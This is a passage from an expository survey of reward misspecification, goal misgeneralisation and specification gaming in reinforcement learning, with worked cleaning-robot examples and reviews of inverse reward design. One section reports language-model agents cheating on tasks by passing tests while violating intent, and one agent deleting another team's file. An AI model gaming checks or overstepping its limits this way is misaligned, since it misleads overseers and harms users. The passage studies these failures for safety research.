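Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, ran a larger comparison with 273 disturbance settings. They trained each policy under its normal procedure, froze it and then changed conditions such as friction, sensor noise and delays. Methods designed to be robust beat ordinary ones by 10.3 points on average under the mildest changes but by only 5.1 under the most severe, and both groups got worse as the changes grew. When several changes came at once, even the strongest robust methods fell below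 half their normal scores. In one test, a robot controlled by a large vision and language model kept 95% of its normal performance under altered gravity but only 33% with blurred images.

These benchmarks mostly apply the same written score before and after the change, so they can reveal faults in policies but not in the score itself. The robot that chooses Quick on carpet would show no fault, because it gets the highest possible score. One of Chen and colleagues' results shows how a good score can hide bad behaviour. Two methods for opening a drawer with a robot arm both scored 99.6% on the task, but one stayed within its joint-strain budget in 84% of attempts and the other never did.

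### Goal misgeneralisation

A frozen policy can fail while still acting competently, like the agent that avoided obstacles but missed the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses the term "goal misgeneralisation" for failures where the policy earns little reward in the new environment, but its behaviour is easier to explain as pursuing some other reward than as following an arbitrary rule. The standard examples belong in the part of the four-way table where the reward is right and the policy is frozen. For instance, the coin agent had earned 10 points for the coin and nothing for reaching the end of the level, but it went to the end instead of the coin.

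In another of its experiments, agents had to collect keys to open chests, and earned reward only for opening chests. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key made sense. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agents still gathered keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a similar case with apples, monsters and protective shields. Agents trained on 25-step runs nearly always had monsters nearby, and learned to value shields. On 200-step runs, they kept collecting shields after all the monsters were gone, and collected fewer apples as a result.

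Formally, this resembles the problem with the robot's weights. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for two goals that have the same best policies in every training situation. *CoinRun* (2023) defines goal misgeneralisation using two rewards that call for the same behaviour in training and different behaviour elsewhere. But the coin agent had the right reward, so more varied training under that reward can correct it. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. The cleaning robot has the wrong penalties, and more varied training under them would only make it choose Quick on carpet more reliably.

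*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why ordinary training can miss the error. In its example, a simulated mouse should look for cheese, which is nearly always in one corner of a maze. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in one maze in a thousand, and total rewards range from 0 to 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average, so training that stops within 0.001 of the best average reward can settle on that policy.

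Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead judge a policy by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible result, in the mazes where that shortfall is largest. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so training concentrates on those mazes. The researchers prove that a policy close to the best by this standard cannot misgeneralise badly in any mixture of the available mazes. In experiments, existing methods of this kind resisted the problem better than ordinary training but did not always avoid it. The proof assumes that the reward is right even in rare situations, where hand-chosen weights are least trustworthy. The researchers acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such cases.

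In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what an agent pursues when training leaves the goal open. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, then offered them 276 pairs of objects. For each agent, a single score per object was enough to predict which object it chose more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, so the agents had fairly consistent preferences that nobody had trained them to have. Goals from an early stage of training often persisted after later training on a different object. Shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, maze agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Such preferences are partly predictable within one set-up, but a rule that predicts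 them there may not hold in another.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, produced an extreme case in a small language model. They first taught it two ways of responding, which were to answer questions labelled A and refuse those labelled B, or to do the reverse. Reinforcement learning on the A questions alone then raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63% and cut accuracy on the B questions from 40% to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label. The researchers built the model to fail this way, so the result shows that such a failure is possible, but not how often it happens by accident.

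### Three objections

A complete reward, which includes everything the owner cares about at the right rates, would hold in every environment. This is consistent with the four steps. *f-IRL* (2020) shows that, under conditions like those set by Fu and colleagues, software can recover a complete reward that depends only on the state, up to an added constant. But it is hard to know whether a given reward is complete.

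*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that a reward that gives the right policy from every state still does so when the robot starts somewhere else, for instance in the bedroom instead of the kitchen. But under the standard models of how an expert behaves, a reward inferred from that behaviour is not guaranteed to give the right policy under arbitrary new dynamics.

Another fix is to make the context a feature, with one set of penalties for hard floors and another for carpet. This is right for noise, because the owner minds noise more at night, but for carpet it may only cover up a mistake. If the owner's rates are 0.3 and 0.2 on every floor, the designer only needs to correct the penalties. Separate weights for two floor types, for day and night, and for an empty or occupied house would also raise the number of weights for three features from three to 24, and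 the designer would have to check behaviour in all eight combinations. Even then, the weights would not account for contexts that nobody has thought of.

The strongest practical objection is that wide ranges of weights often work, as they did for the simulated arm that pressed buttons. A wide range gives some protection when the new environment resembles the old one. If the robot moves to a hard-floored home twice the size of the flat, where each mode removes the same percentage of dirt but takes twice the time and energy, it still chooses Standard under both pairs of penalties. In a home three times the size, it switches to Quick under penalties of 0.5 and 0.3 but stays with Standard under 0.3 and 0.2. The food-and-water reward failed in a similar way when the food was not nearby, because each trip took longer.

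A designer can calculate these limits before moving the robot. For the first pair, the robot switches when the home is 2.5 times the size of the flat, and for the second, when it is four times the size. The calculation also shows that the percentage of dirt is a questionable feature, because it does not grow with the house, while minutes and watt-hours do. A larger house therefore makes cleaning look less worthwhile. If the designer had measured dirt in grams, a house three times the size would have held about three times as much, and the robot would have kept choosing Standard.

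## Reward misspecification and specification gaming

Measuring dirt in grams would stop the robot from neglecting large houses, but a robot that can open its own bin could then tip the dust back onto the floor and collect it again for more points. It could do this in the test flat, without any change of environment.

Reward misspecification is any mismatch between the proxy reward and the true objective that changes which behaviour is best. Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is behaviour that scores well on the written reward while defeating its purpose. A reward can be misspecified before any agent has used it, and so before any gaming has occurred.

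Other papers use the terms more broadly. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) calls a reward misspecified if the policy the agent finds for it doesn't meet the user's expectations. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) attributes gaming to misspecification, but counts the training environment and any auxiliary rewards as part of the specification. Under either definition, gaming always involves misspecification, but if misspecification means only that the best behaviour has changed, gaming and misspecification can each occur without the other.

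### A vacuum cleaner, a boat and a robot on carpet

Russell and Norvig (1995) warned in *Artificial Intelligence* that if an agent's success is measured by the amount of dirt it cleans up, a clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up.

Suppose the test flat holds 100 grams of dirt and each gram earns one point. A Standard clean collects 90 grams and scores 74 after the penalties for time and energy. The robot could then dump those 90 grams in a heap and vacuum them up again. If this took one minute and one watt-hour, it would score 90 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 89.2, more than the clean itself, and the robot could repeat it until the run ended.

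Heavier penalties can't fix this, because penalties heavy enough to stop the trick would also stop the cleaning. If the robot loses a points per minute and b points per watt-hour, the trick lowers its score only when a + b is above 90. But even Quick, which collects 70 grams in 10 minutes with 10 watt-hours, lowers its score when a + b is above 7.

The designer has to change the feature instead. Russell and Norvig would prefer to measure how clean the floor is, though they concede that this is harder than weighing the dirt. Lecture slides from the University of Washington mention a penalty for dumping dirt as an option. If the robot loses a point for each gram it dumps, it gains nothing by dumping dirt and collecting it again, for the same reason that an agent cannot gain by repeatedly collecting a potential-based bonus. *The Vacuum World*, a University of Washington teaching simulation,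 gives 100 points for each piece of dirt the robot is holding, so a piece that it drops and picks up again still counts only once.

A robot with a sealed bin could safely use the original reward because it can't perform the trick. Whether a reward is misspecified therefore depends on what the agent can do.

A well-known case is a boat in the racing game CoastRunners, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect success in the race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored about 20% higher than human players. The reward was misspecified because circling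 could score more than completing the course normally, and the agent gamed it by circling instead of finishing the race. Krakovna and colleagues describe the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy because it was not potential-based. The boat was still on its original course, so the failure did not require a change in environment.

The robot that chose Quick on carpet is harder to classify. Its reward was misspecified, since the owner's rates favoured Deep. But few people would call its behaviour gaming, because it found no loophole and did clean the carpet, only less thoroughly than the owner wanted.

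Krakovna and colleagues say they have no objective way to separate gaming from a clever solution. In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. It earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the block upside down. The Go program AlphaGo also surprised human experts with a move against the champion Lee Sedol, but that move served the intended goal.

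*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a more precise test. It compares policies against a chosen base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy, so the result depends on which base policy is chosen. If the carpet robot's base policy is to keep running Standard, switching to Quick lowers the owner's score from 34.5 to 34, which counts as hacking as long as the two rewards were correlated under Standard. If the base policy is Quick, the score has not fallen and there is no hacking.

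Gaming can also occur when the intended behaviour would earn the most reward. Suppose CoastRunners gave such a large bonus for a fast finish that circling could never match it. The reward would no longer be misspecified, but an agent that discovered the lagoon early and then stopped exploring would still circle there, scoring fairly well without racing. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) note in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that some known examples of reward hacking do not maximise the proxy reward.

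### Wrong weights, wrong measures and too narrow a scope

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, deliberately wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulations and trained agents on them. They sorted the faults into three types. Suppose a city wants short commutes and, to save fuel, little acceleration. A reward with a misweighting error includes both goals but makes the penalty for acceleration too small. One with an ontological error uses the wrong measure, such as average speed instead of commute time. One with a scope error covers too small an area, such as highways only, so the trained agent can push congestion onto local streets.

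| Simulation | Fault in the proxy | Type | Did the true reward fall as agents grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Weight | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Weight | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Measure | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| Pandemic | Penalty for harm to health too small | Weight | No |
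| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Measure | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid (Atari game) | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weight | No |
| Riverraid (Atari game) | Penalty for shooting added | Measure | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk instead of cost | Measure | Yes, gradually |

In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a highway full of simulated human drivers. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp, because the reward was based on average speed. For example, if all twenty cars would travel at 17 metres per second after a merge, parking one so that the other nineteen travel at 20 raises the average to 19. The commute time also rises, because the people in the parked car are stuck.

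Pan and colleagues made the networks between 100 and 10,000 times larger, depending on the simulation. As the networks grew, the proxy reward tended to rise and the true reward to fall. In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward dropped sharply at a particular size, where the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. Someone testing gradually larger agents would have had little warning of the drop. Other increases in capability could also lower the true reward. Finer control over acceleration lowered it in the traffic simulation, and more testing for infection lowered it slightly in the pandemic simulation.

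Some of these agents did a good job of what their misspecified rewards described, rather than gaming them. In the pandemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. They did worse on the true reward because it also penalized the political unpopularity of restricting people who could not yet see an emergency. In the glucose simulation, larger networks gave patients more insulin and so reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. The true reward there was based on the expense for a patient with little money, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. At those prices, avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units, but the larger networks' treatment was still more expensive.

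As the networks grew, the true reward fell for only one of the four weight errors, but for three of the four wrong measures and the single scope error. This is mildly reassuring for people who set weights by hand, but nine invented examples can't show how common such failures are, and the results depend heavily on how wrong each weight was. A weight error that doesn't lower the true reward in larger networks can still lower it with longer training. For example, when an agent was trained on Riverraid with too little weight on smooth movement, its true reward rose at first and then fell.

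These failures occurred even though the proxies were usually positively correlated with the true rewards. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 runs of each agent they checked, and the exception was the reward that replaced commute time with average speed. The correlation was weaker for trained agents than for agents near the start of training. A designer who checks a reward on ordinary runs may therefore find that it follows the true objective closely, and then train an agent that seeks out cases where it does not.

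The researchers also tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent. Each of their detectors scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing scores 50%.

### Leaving something out

Leaving political cost out of the pandemic reward gave it a weight of zero. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* says that an objective covering only one aspect of the environment "may implicitly express indifference" to the others. Its example is a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room with a vase in the way. The reward is the same whether or not the vase breaks, so the robot has reason to break it if doing so helps the task at all. With the cleaning robot's penalty of 0.5 points per minute, the robot would take a route through the vase that saved two seconds, because that route would score about 0.017 points more.

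A robot that breaks a vase while moving a box across a room still delivers the box, so this is misspecification without gaming. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but according to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, designers probably can't identify and penalise every possible disruption. If the designer instead penalised all change, the robot would also resist natural changes and other people's actions.

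The damage can be much greater when the agent can gain reward by sacrificing things the reward omits. Skalse and colleagues describe a proof by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell that optimizing a proxy that covers only some of the relevant features can make the true reward arbitrarily low. The proof assumes that each further gain in a feature is worth less than the last and requires a larger sacrifice elsewhere. The agent keeps sacrificing the omitted features because losing them doesn't lower its reward.

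### When a proxy can never mislead

Some omissions from a reward function are harmless. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy reward that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen never scores a worse set of clean rooms above a better one. But if the proxy also gives 0 for the bedroom, cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms.

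Their definition generalises this. Let J1 and J2 be a policy's expected total under two rewards. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J1(π) < J1(π′) and J2(π) > J2(π′)

and unhackable otherwise. Ties do not count. If a proxy and a true reward are unhackable, no change of policy that raises one can lower the other.

A proxy that simplifies the weights can also be hackable. Suppose the true values of cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2. A proxy that gives 1 for each room is then safe. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning the kitchen alone. Cleaning all three rooms is still best under both rewards, so this proxy is hackable without being misspecified. It could do harm during learning if the robot switched from cleaning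 the kitchen to cleaning the other two rooms, which would gain a point on the proxy and lose half a point of true reward.

So far the robot has made definite choices. If it may also act at random, almost no proxies are unhackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent, meaning they rank every policy the same way, or if one is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same score. The proxy that ignored the kitchen, for example, is no longer harmless. A robot that cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The proxy therefore ranks the attic cleaner higher, while the true reward ranks it lower.

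The general argument is easiest to follow for an agent that can flip a weighted coin at the start of a run and remember the result:

1. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither is trivial. They must share a best policy and a worst one, since otherwise a move from one reward's best or worst policy to the other's would raise one total and lower the other.
2. By using the coin to choose between the best policy and the worst, the agent can match any given policy's total under one of the rewards.
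3. If matching that policy under the other reward takes a different coin, a coin halfway between the two beats the policy under one reward and loses to it under the other. That would make the pair hackable.
4. So the same coin must match each policy under both rewards, which means that the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

Skalse and colleagues extend the result to agents that cannot remember a coin flip and have to choose afresh at each step.

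For hand-chosen weights, the theorem means that any error in a trade-off rate makes the reward hackable, as long as the agent can vary the features independently. On the hard floor, penalties of 0.5 and 0.3 rank the robot's modes in the same order as penalties of 0.3 and 0.2, with Standard first, then Deep, then Quick. A coin flip between Quick and Standard breaks the agreement:

| | Score with 0.5 and 0.3 | Score with 0.3 and 0.2 |
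|---|---|---|
| Deep | 63 | 76 |
| Quick or Standard, with equal chance | 68 | 72.5 |

If the designer set the rates at 0.5 and 0.3 but the owner's rates are 0.3 and 0.2, the pair of rewards is hackable. However, Standard is still the best policy under both rewards, so a robot that finds the best policy does what the owner wants.

For any finite list of policies that do not all behave alike, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward has some unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. Suppose the robot can use only its three modes, with no coin flips, and the owner's rates are 0.3 and 0.2. Raising the time penalty from 0.3 leaves the ranking unchanged until the penalty reaches two-thirds of a point, where Deep and Quick tie at 61.3. At that penalty, the proxy differs from the owner's reward but reverses none of the owner's preferences. Above it, the proxy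 ranks Quick over Deep. The theorem guarantees only that such a proxy exists, and a designer who doesn't know the owner's rates can't tell where the tie is.

The original theorem still applies if we consider only policies that score close to the best on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because both groups still contain a continuous range of random behaviour.

The theorem counts any reversal, however small the difference in reward and however unlikely the agent is to come across it, so it does not show that hacking is likely or serious. It also counts policies that do badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which is improbable and would hardly be a problem. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and say that hackability is "far from a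 guarantee of hacking". They suggest ignoring reversals below a certain size, or weighting each one by how likely it is to occur during training.

The definition in *Correlated Proxies* is less strict, since it counts reward hacking only when the optimised policy does worse than the base policy. This makes it possible to prove more useful guarantees. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a method for correcting a proxy and proves, under its assumptions, that the corrected reward is not hackable in this sense.

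### Two rewards that went wrong together

Even if a designer tests each part of a reward separately, the combined reward may have unexpected effects. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained agents to play NetHack, a game set in a large dungeon. They had a language model choose between many pairs of game messages and built an intrinsic reward from its choices. In one task, they added this to an extrinsic reward of 50 for finding the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. The agents succeeded about 30% of the time, while no earlier method had made meaningful progress on the task without human demonstrations.

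But the agents almost never went below the first level. They survived for thousands of steps until they met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. They killed and ate it, then approached another monster without attacking. If an agent survived long enough, the hallucination made the monster look like the oracle, and the software marked the task complete.

Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition": rewards that each produce aligned behaviour alone can produce misaligned behaviour together. The task reward was faulty from the start, because an agent could earn it with an imaginary oracle, but the agent trained on that reward alone did not discover the trick. Adding the intrinsic reward gave the agent the survival skills to exploit the fault. A reward can therefore look safe when tested alone simply because the agent in the test is too weak to find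 the fault.

The result was also fragile. When the researchers reworded the language model's instructions without changing their meaning much, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and find the real oracle. In a version of the task that did not count hallucinated oracles, agents trained with the combined reward still performed well but succeeded less often.

### How often current agents cheat

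Recent measurements of specification gaming mostly concern language-model agents that write software or do other computer tasks. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, describes reward hacking in such agents as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8% and that the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

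Pan and colleagues predicted that reward hacking would become more pronounced as agents became more powerful, unless developers took countermeasures. However, some of the most capable current models are among those that cheat least. This doesn't contradict the earlier experiments, because they trained agents of different sizes on the same faulty reward, while current models also differ in how their developers trained them.

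Cheating rates also depend heavily on the circumstances. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with six models and about 20,000 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Measured rates can also be too low. The British government's AI Security Institute uses a language model to search records of agents' work for cheating, and treats its figures as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases.

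Gray Swan's test covers much more than hand-weighted rewards. Its agents receive tasks to complete, not a sum of weighted features, and cheating includes crossing a boundary as well as fooling a scoring system. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. This is more like breaking the vase than circling in the lagoon, and a rate that combines such cases does not measure how often hand-chosen weights lead to gaming.

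## Treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer meant

The agents described so far treat the written reward as a full statement of what the designer wants. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that an agent should instead treat the reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and take into account where the designer tested it. Alice never tested her robot near lava, so the lack of a lava penalty isn't evidence that she is indifferent to lava.

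They compare this to ordinary conversation. A listener who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that some are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. In the same way, the robot can infer what the designer meant from the weights the designer chose.

### Working backwards from the weights

The method rests on one assumption: the better the behaviour a proxy produces in the design environment, judged by the true objective, the more likely the designer is to write that proxy. The experts' rewards for the hunger-and-thirst task fit this fairly well, since most of them worked in the easy layout and fewer than half in the hard one. As a formula, the assumption is

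P(proxy | true weights) ∝ exp(β × expected true value)

where the expected true value is what the agent's behaviour under the proxy is worth to the designer, on average, in the design environment. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The number β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. If β is zero, the designer picks a proxy at random, and if it is very large, the designer almost always picks one of the best.

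Bayes' rule turns this round, to give the probability of each possible set of true weights w once the robot has seen the proxy:

P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·F) / Z(w)

F denotes the feature totals that the proxy's behaviour produces in the design environment, and w·F is the sum of those totals weighted by w. P(w) is the prior, or how plausible w was before anyone wrote a reward. Z(w) is the normalising constant, which sums exp(β × w·F′) over every proxy the designer could have written, where F′ denotes the feature totals that proxy would have produced.

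For example, the cleaning robot's designer wrote penalties of 0.5 per minute and 0.3 per watt-hour. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that the designer could have written only the four pairs of penalties below, that each pair was equally likely beforehand to match the owner's true rates, and that β is 0.5.

| Owner's true penalties (minute, watt-hour) | Best mode in the test flat | Chance that the designer writes 0.5 and 0.3 | Probability after seeing 0.5 and 0.3 |
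|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.3 | Standard | 50% | 44% |
| 0.3 and 0.2 | Standard | 47% | 42% |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | Deep | 15% | 14% |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | Quick | under 1% | under 1% |

In the second row, the owner's rates are 0.3 and 0.2, which makes Standard worth 80 in the flat, Deep 76 and Quick 65. Two of the four proxies lead to Standard, one to Deep and one to Quick, so the chance that the designer writes 0.5 and 0.3 is e^40 / (2e^40 + e^38 + e^32.5), or 47%. After seeing the designer's weights, the robot has good reason to doubt the bottom two rows but almost no reason to prefer the first row to the second.

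Without Z(w), the inference would wrongly favor light penalties. Penalties of 0.1 and 0.1 make Standard worth 86, while penalties of 0.5 and 0.3 make it worth 74, so the lighter pair would look about 400 times as likely. But light penalties raise the score of every mode, so the higher score isn't evidence that the owner has them in mind. Dividing by Z(w) corrects for this by comparing the proxy the designer chose with the ones they passed over.

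Z(w) is also the hard part to compute. With ten weights and ten possible values for each, there are ten billion proxies, and the software has to solve a planning problem for each one to find its feature totals. If the weights can take any value, the sum becomes an integral over infinitely many planning problems.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate the sum over proxies in two ways. The first sums over only a sample of proxies plus the candidate w itself, and they found that including w helped. The second sums instead over all the runs the robot could make in the design environment. This is equivalent to finding the behaviour that the proxy produces there and applying a standard method of inverse reinforcement learning as if an expert had demonstrated that behaviour β times, where β is higher when the designer is assumed to be more reliable.

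### Planning when the weights are uncertain

On carpet, the two most likely pairs of penalties lead to different choices. The robot should choose Quick if the penalties are 0.5 and 0.3, and Deep if they are 0.3 and 0.2. If it chooses the mode with the best expected score, it ignores this uncertainty and acts as if it had a single reward, because the expected score of a run under a linear reward is its score under the average weights. If the two pairs are equally likely, the average penalties are 0.4 and 0.25. Deep then scores 37 and Quick 32.25, so the robot runs Deep.

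That is a reasonable gamble on carpet, where Deep gains 15 points over Quick if the owner has the lighter rates and loses 5.5 if not. It is much worse on lava. Testing on dirt and grass gives no information about the weight on lava, so the inference leaves that weight's average unchanged. If large positive and large negative weights were equally plausible beforehand, the average is zero, and the robot drives through the lava as it would have under Alice's original reward.

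Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use risk-averse planning. They sample possible weights from the posterior (the probability distribution that the inference produces) and choose the route whose lowest score across the sampled weights is highest. In their tests, taking the worst case separately at each step worked better than taking it once for the whole route. With separate steps, it is enough for one set of sampled weights to penalise lava and another to penalise a different hazard, whereas judging the whole route at once requires a single set that penalises every hazard.

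Worst-case planning needs a reference point, because adding a constant to every score under one set of weights can change which case is worst. Suppose the cleaning robot measures each mode on carpet against Quick. Quick scores zero under both pairs of penalties, while Deep scores −5.5 in its worst case, so the robot picks Quick. If it measures against Deep instead, Deep scores zero and Quick scores −15 in its worst case, so the robot again picks the mode the designer chose as the reference.

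"Inverse Reward Design" compares three reference points: the starting state, the average features of the robot's behaviour in the design environment, and a measure of how much reward was available overall. The average features worked best, probably because the test maps still allowed routes much like the original ones. According to the paper, the right choice probably depends on the situation.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) applies caution during training instead, by weakening the agent's learning updates where the written reward is probably far from the true one.

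### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid on which a robot moves in four directions towards a target. The design map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The true objective was to reach the target quickly while avoiding grass and lava.

In two versions, the robot had features that identified each type of terrain. The first had a feature for lava, but the design map contained no lava, so the proxy's weight on it was meaningless. In the second, two sensors identified the terrain and always agreed on the design map. On the test map, one sensor classified lava as grass and the other classified it as the target. A robot that follows the proxy literally can mistake lava for its goal, while a cautious one looks for a target that both sensors identify.

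The other two versions were more realistic, because the robot had no feature for lava. For each cell, it received 50 measurements whose typical values depended on the hidden terrain. The designer wanted to give a reward of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and had forgotten that lava might exist. In one version, the researchers fitted a linear reward directly to the measurements, using 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains. In the other, a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on the label.

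When the features were known, the robot that used inverse reward design took routes that touched lava much less often than the robot that followed the proxy reward literally. The results were similar when the reward depended directly on the 50 measurements, even though nobody had told the robot that lava existed. Lava produced unfamiliar measurements, and rewards that penalised those measurements fit the design map as well as the reward the designer wrote.

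Every method did worse with the classifier. It had no label for lava, so there was a fair chance of it misclassifying at least one lava cell as a target, and the literal robot would head for that cell. Inverse reward design also suffered, because it now had to fit a linear reward on the measurements to behaviour planned on the labels. This is a serious weakness in practice, since many robots perceive the world through classifiers.

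The experiments also used no human designers. The proxies were random in the first two versions, and the researchers set them in the others. A reviewer of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper called the test environments toy problems and asked for a real problem with a reward from a person.

### What the inference takes for granted

Worst-case planning makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar, including things its owner would like. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, which the robot would avoid for the same reason it avoids lava. Such a robot could be nearly useless in a world where most new things are harmless. They suggest that the robot should use its uncertainty to decide when to ask the designer a question.

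The true reward also has to be among the candidates. If Lavaland described terrain by its red, green and blue colour values, probably no weighted sum of the three would express what Alice wants, and the method could not recover it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes linear rewards as a simplification that makes this kind of inference tractable and easier to explain, so allowing nonlinear rewards would make it harder to compute and explain.

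The model of the designer is also simple. It assigns lower probability to worse proxies but does not account for errors that many designers share. In the hunger-and-thirst study, for example, designers commonly graded each condition on its own. An inference method that modeled this habit could correct for it.

Finally, the software needs information about which layouts the designer had in mind. Participant P23's reward worked in the easy layout but produced an agent that never ate in the hard one. If the software is given only the easy layout as the one P23 had in mind, it can treat the reward as unreliable elsewhere. If its input says that P23 approved the reward for the hard layout too, it will infer that P23 wanted an agent that never eats.

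### A separate reward for each environment

Designers usually look for one set of weights that works in every test environment. This is frustrating, because a change that fixes the behavior in one environment often breaks it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a different reward for each environment, then use software to combine them.

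Suppose the cleaning robot's owner wants Standard on the hard floor and Deep on carpet. The designer could write penalties of 0.5 and 0.3 for the hard-floored flat, and 0.2 and 0.1 for the carpeted house. Neither pair works in both places, because the first leads to Quick on carpet and the second makes Deep win by a single point on the hard floor. But both pairs are evidence of what the same owner wants. The designer doesn't have to find a pair that works in both places, because the software multiplies the two likelihoods, which favours pairs that would produce both approved behaviours, such as 0.3 and 0.2.

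Ratner and colleagues tested this with people recruited online. Thirty of them used sliders to set weights for navigation on five grid maps, and 60 set four weights for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Each person tried both methods. Across the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average, and people rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. It also led to 69.8% less regret in new environments.

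Some of that gain might come from the inference rather than the separate rewards. To check, Ratner and colleagues applied the same inference to the single rewards that people had written for all the environments together. This improved the single rewards on the grid maps, but separate rewards still led to significantly less regret on both the grid maps and the arm. None of the gain came from caution, because the robot planned using the average of the posterior.

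In further experiments, on grid maps only, the method had a clear advantage when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. With two types, the trade-off was easy to find by either method, and with all five, each map was as complicated as the whole problem. The method saved significant time with five maps, but not with three, seven or nine, although regret was lower in all four cases. Over a wider range of maps, the average reductions were smaller, at 25.7% for time and 43.6% for regret.

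The researchers also measured how many sets of weights would produce the right behaviour on each map. Weights were quicker to tune on maps where many sets worked, but they led to more regret later. The cleaning robot's hard floor was an easy test of this kind.

One limitation is that the participants didn't have to decide what they wanted, because the software showed them the ideal route and they adjusted the weights until the robot followed it. A designer working on a real robot has no ideal route to copy.

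### Asking about second-best behaviour

A finished reward function mainly shows which behaviour the designer thinks is best in the design environment. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) try to learn more by asking the designer to choose between reward functions that software proposes.

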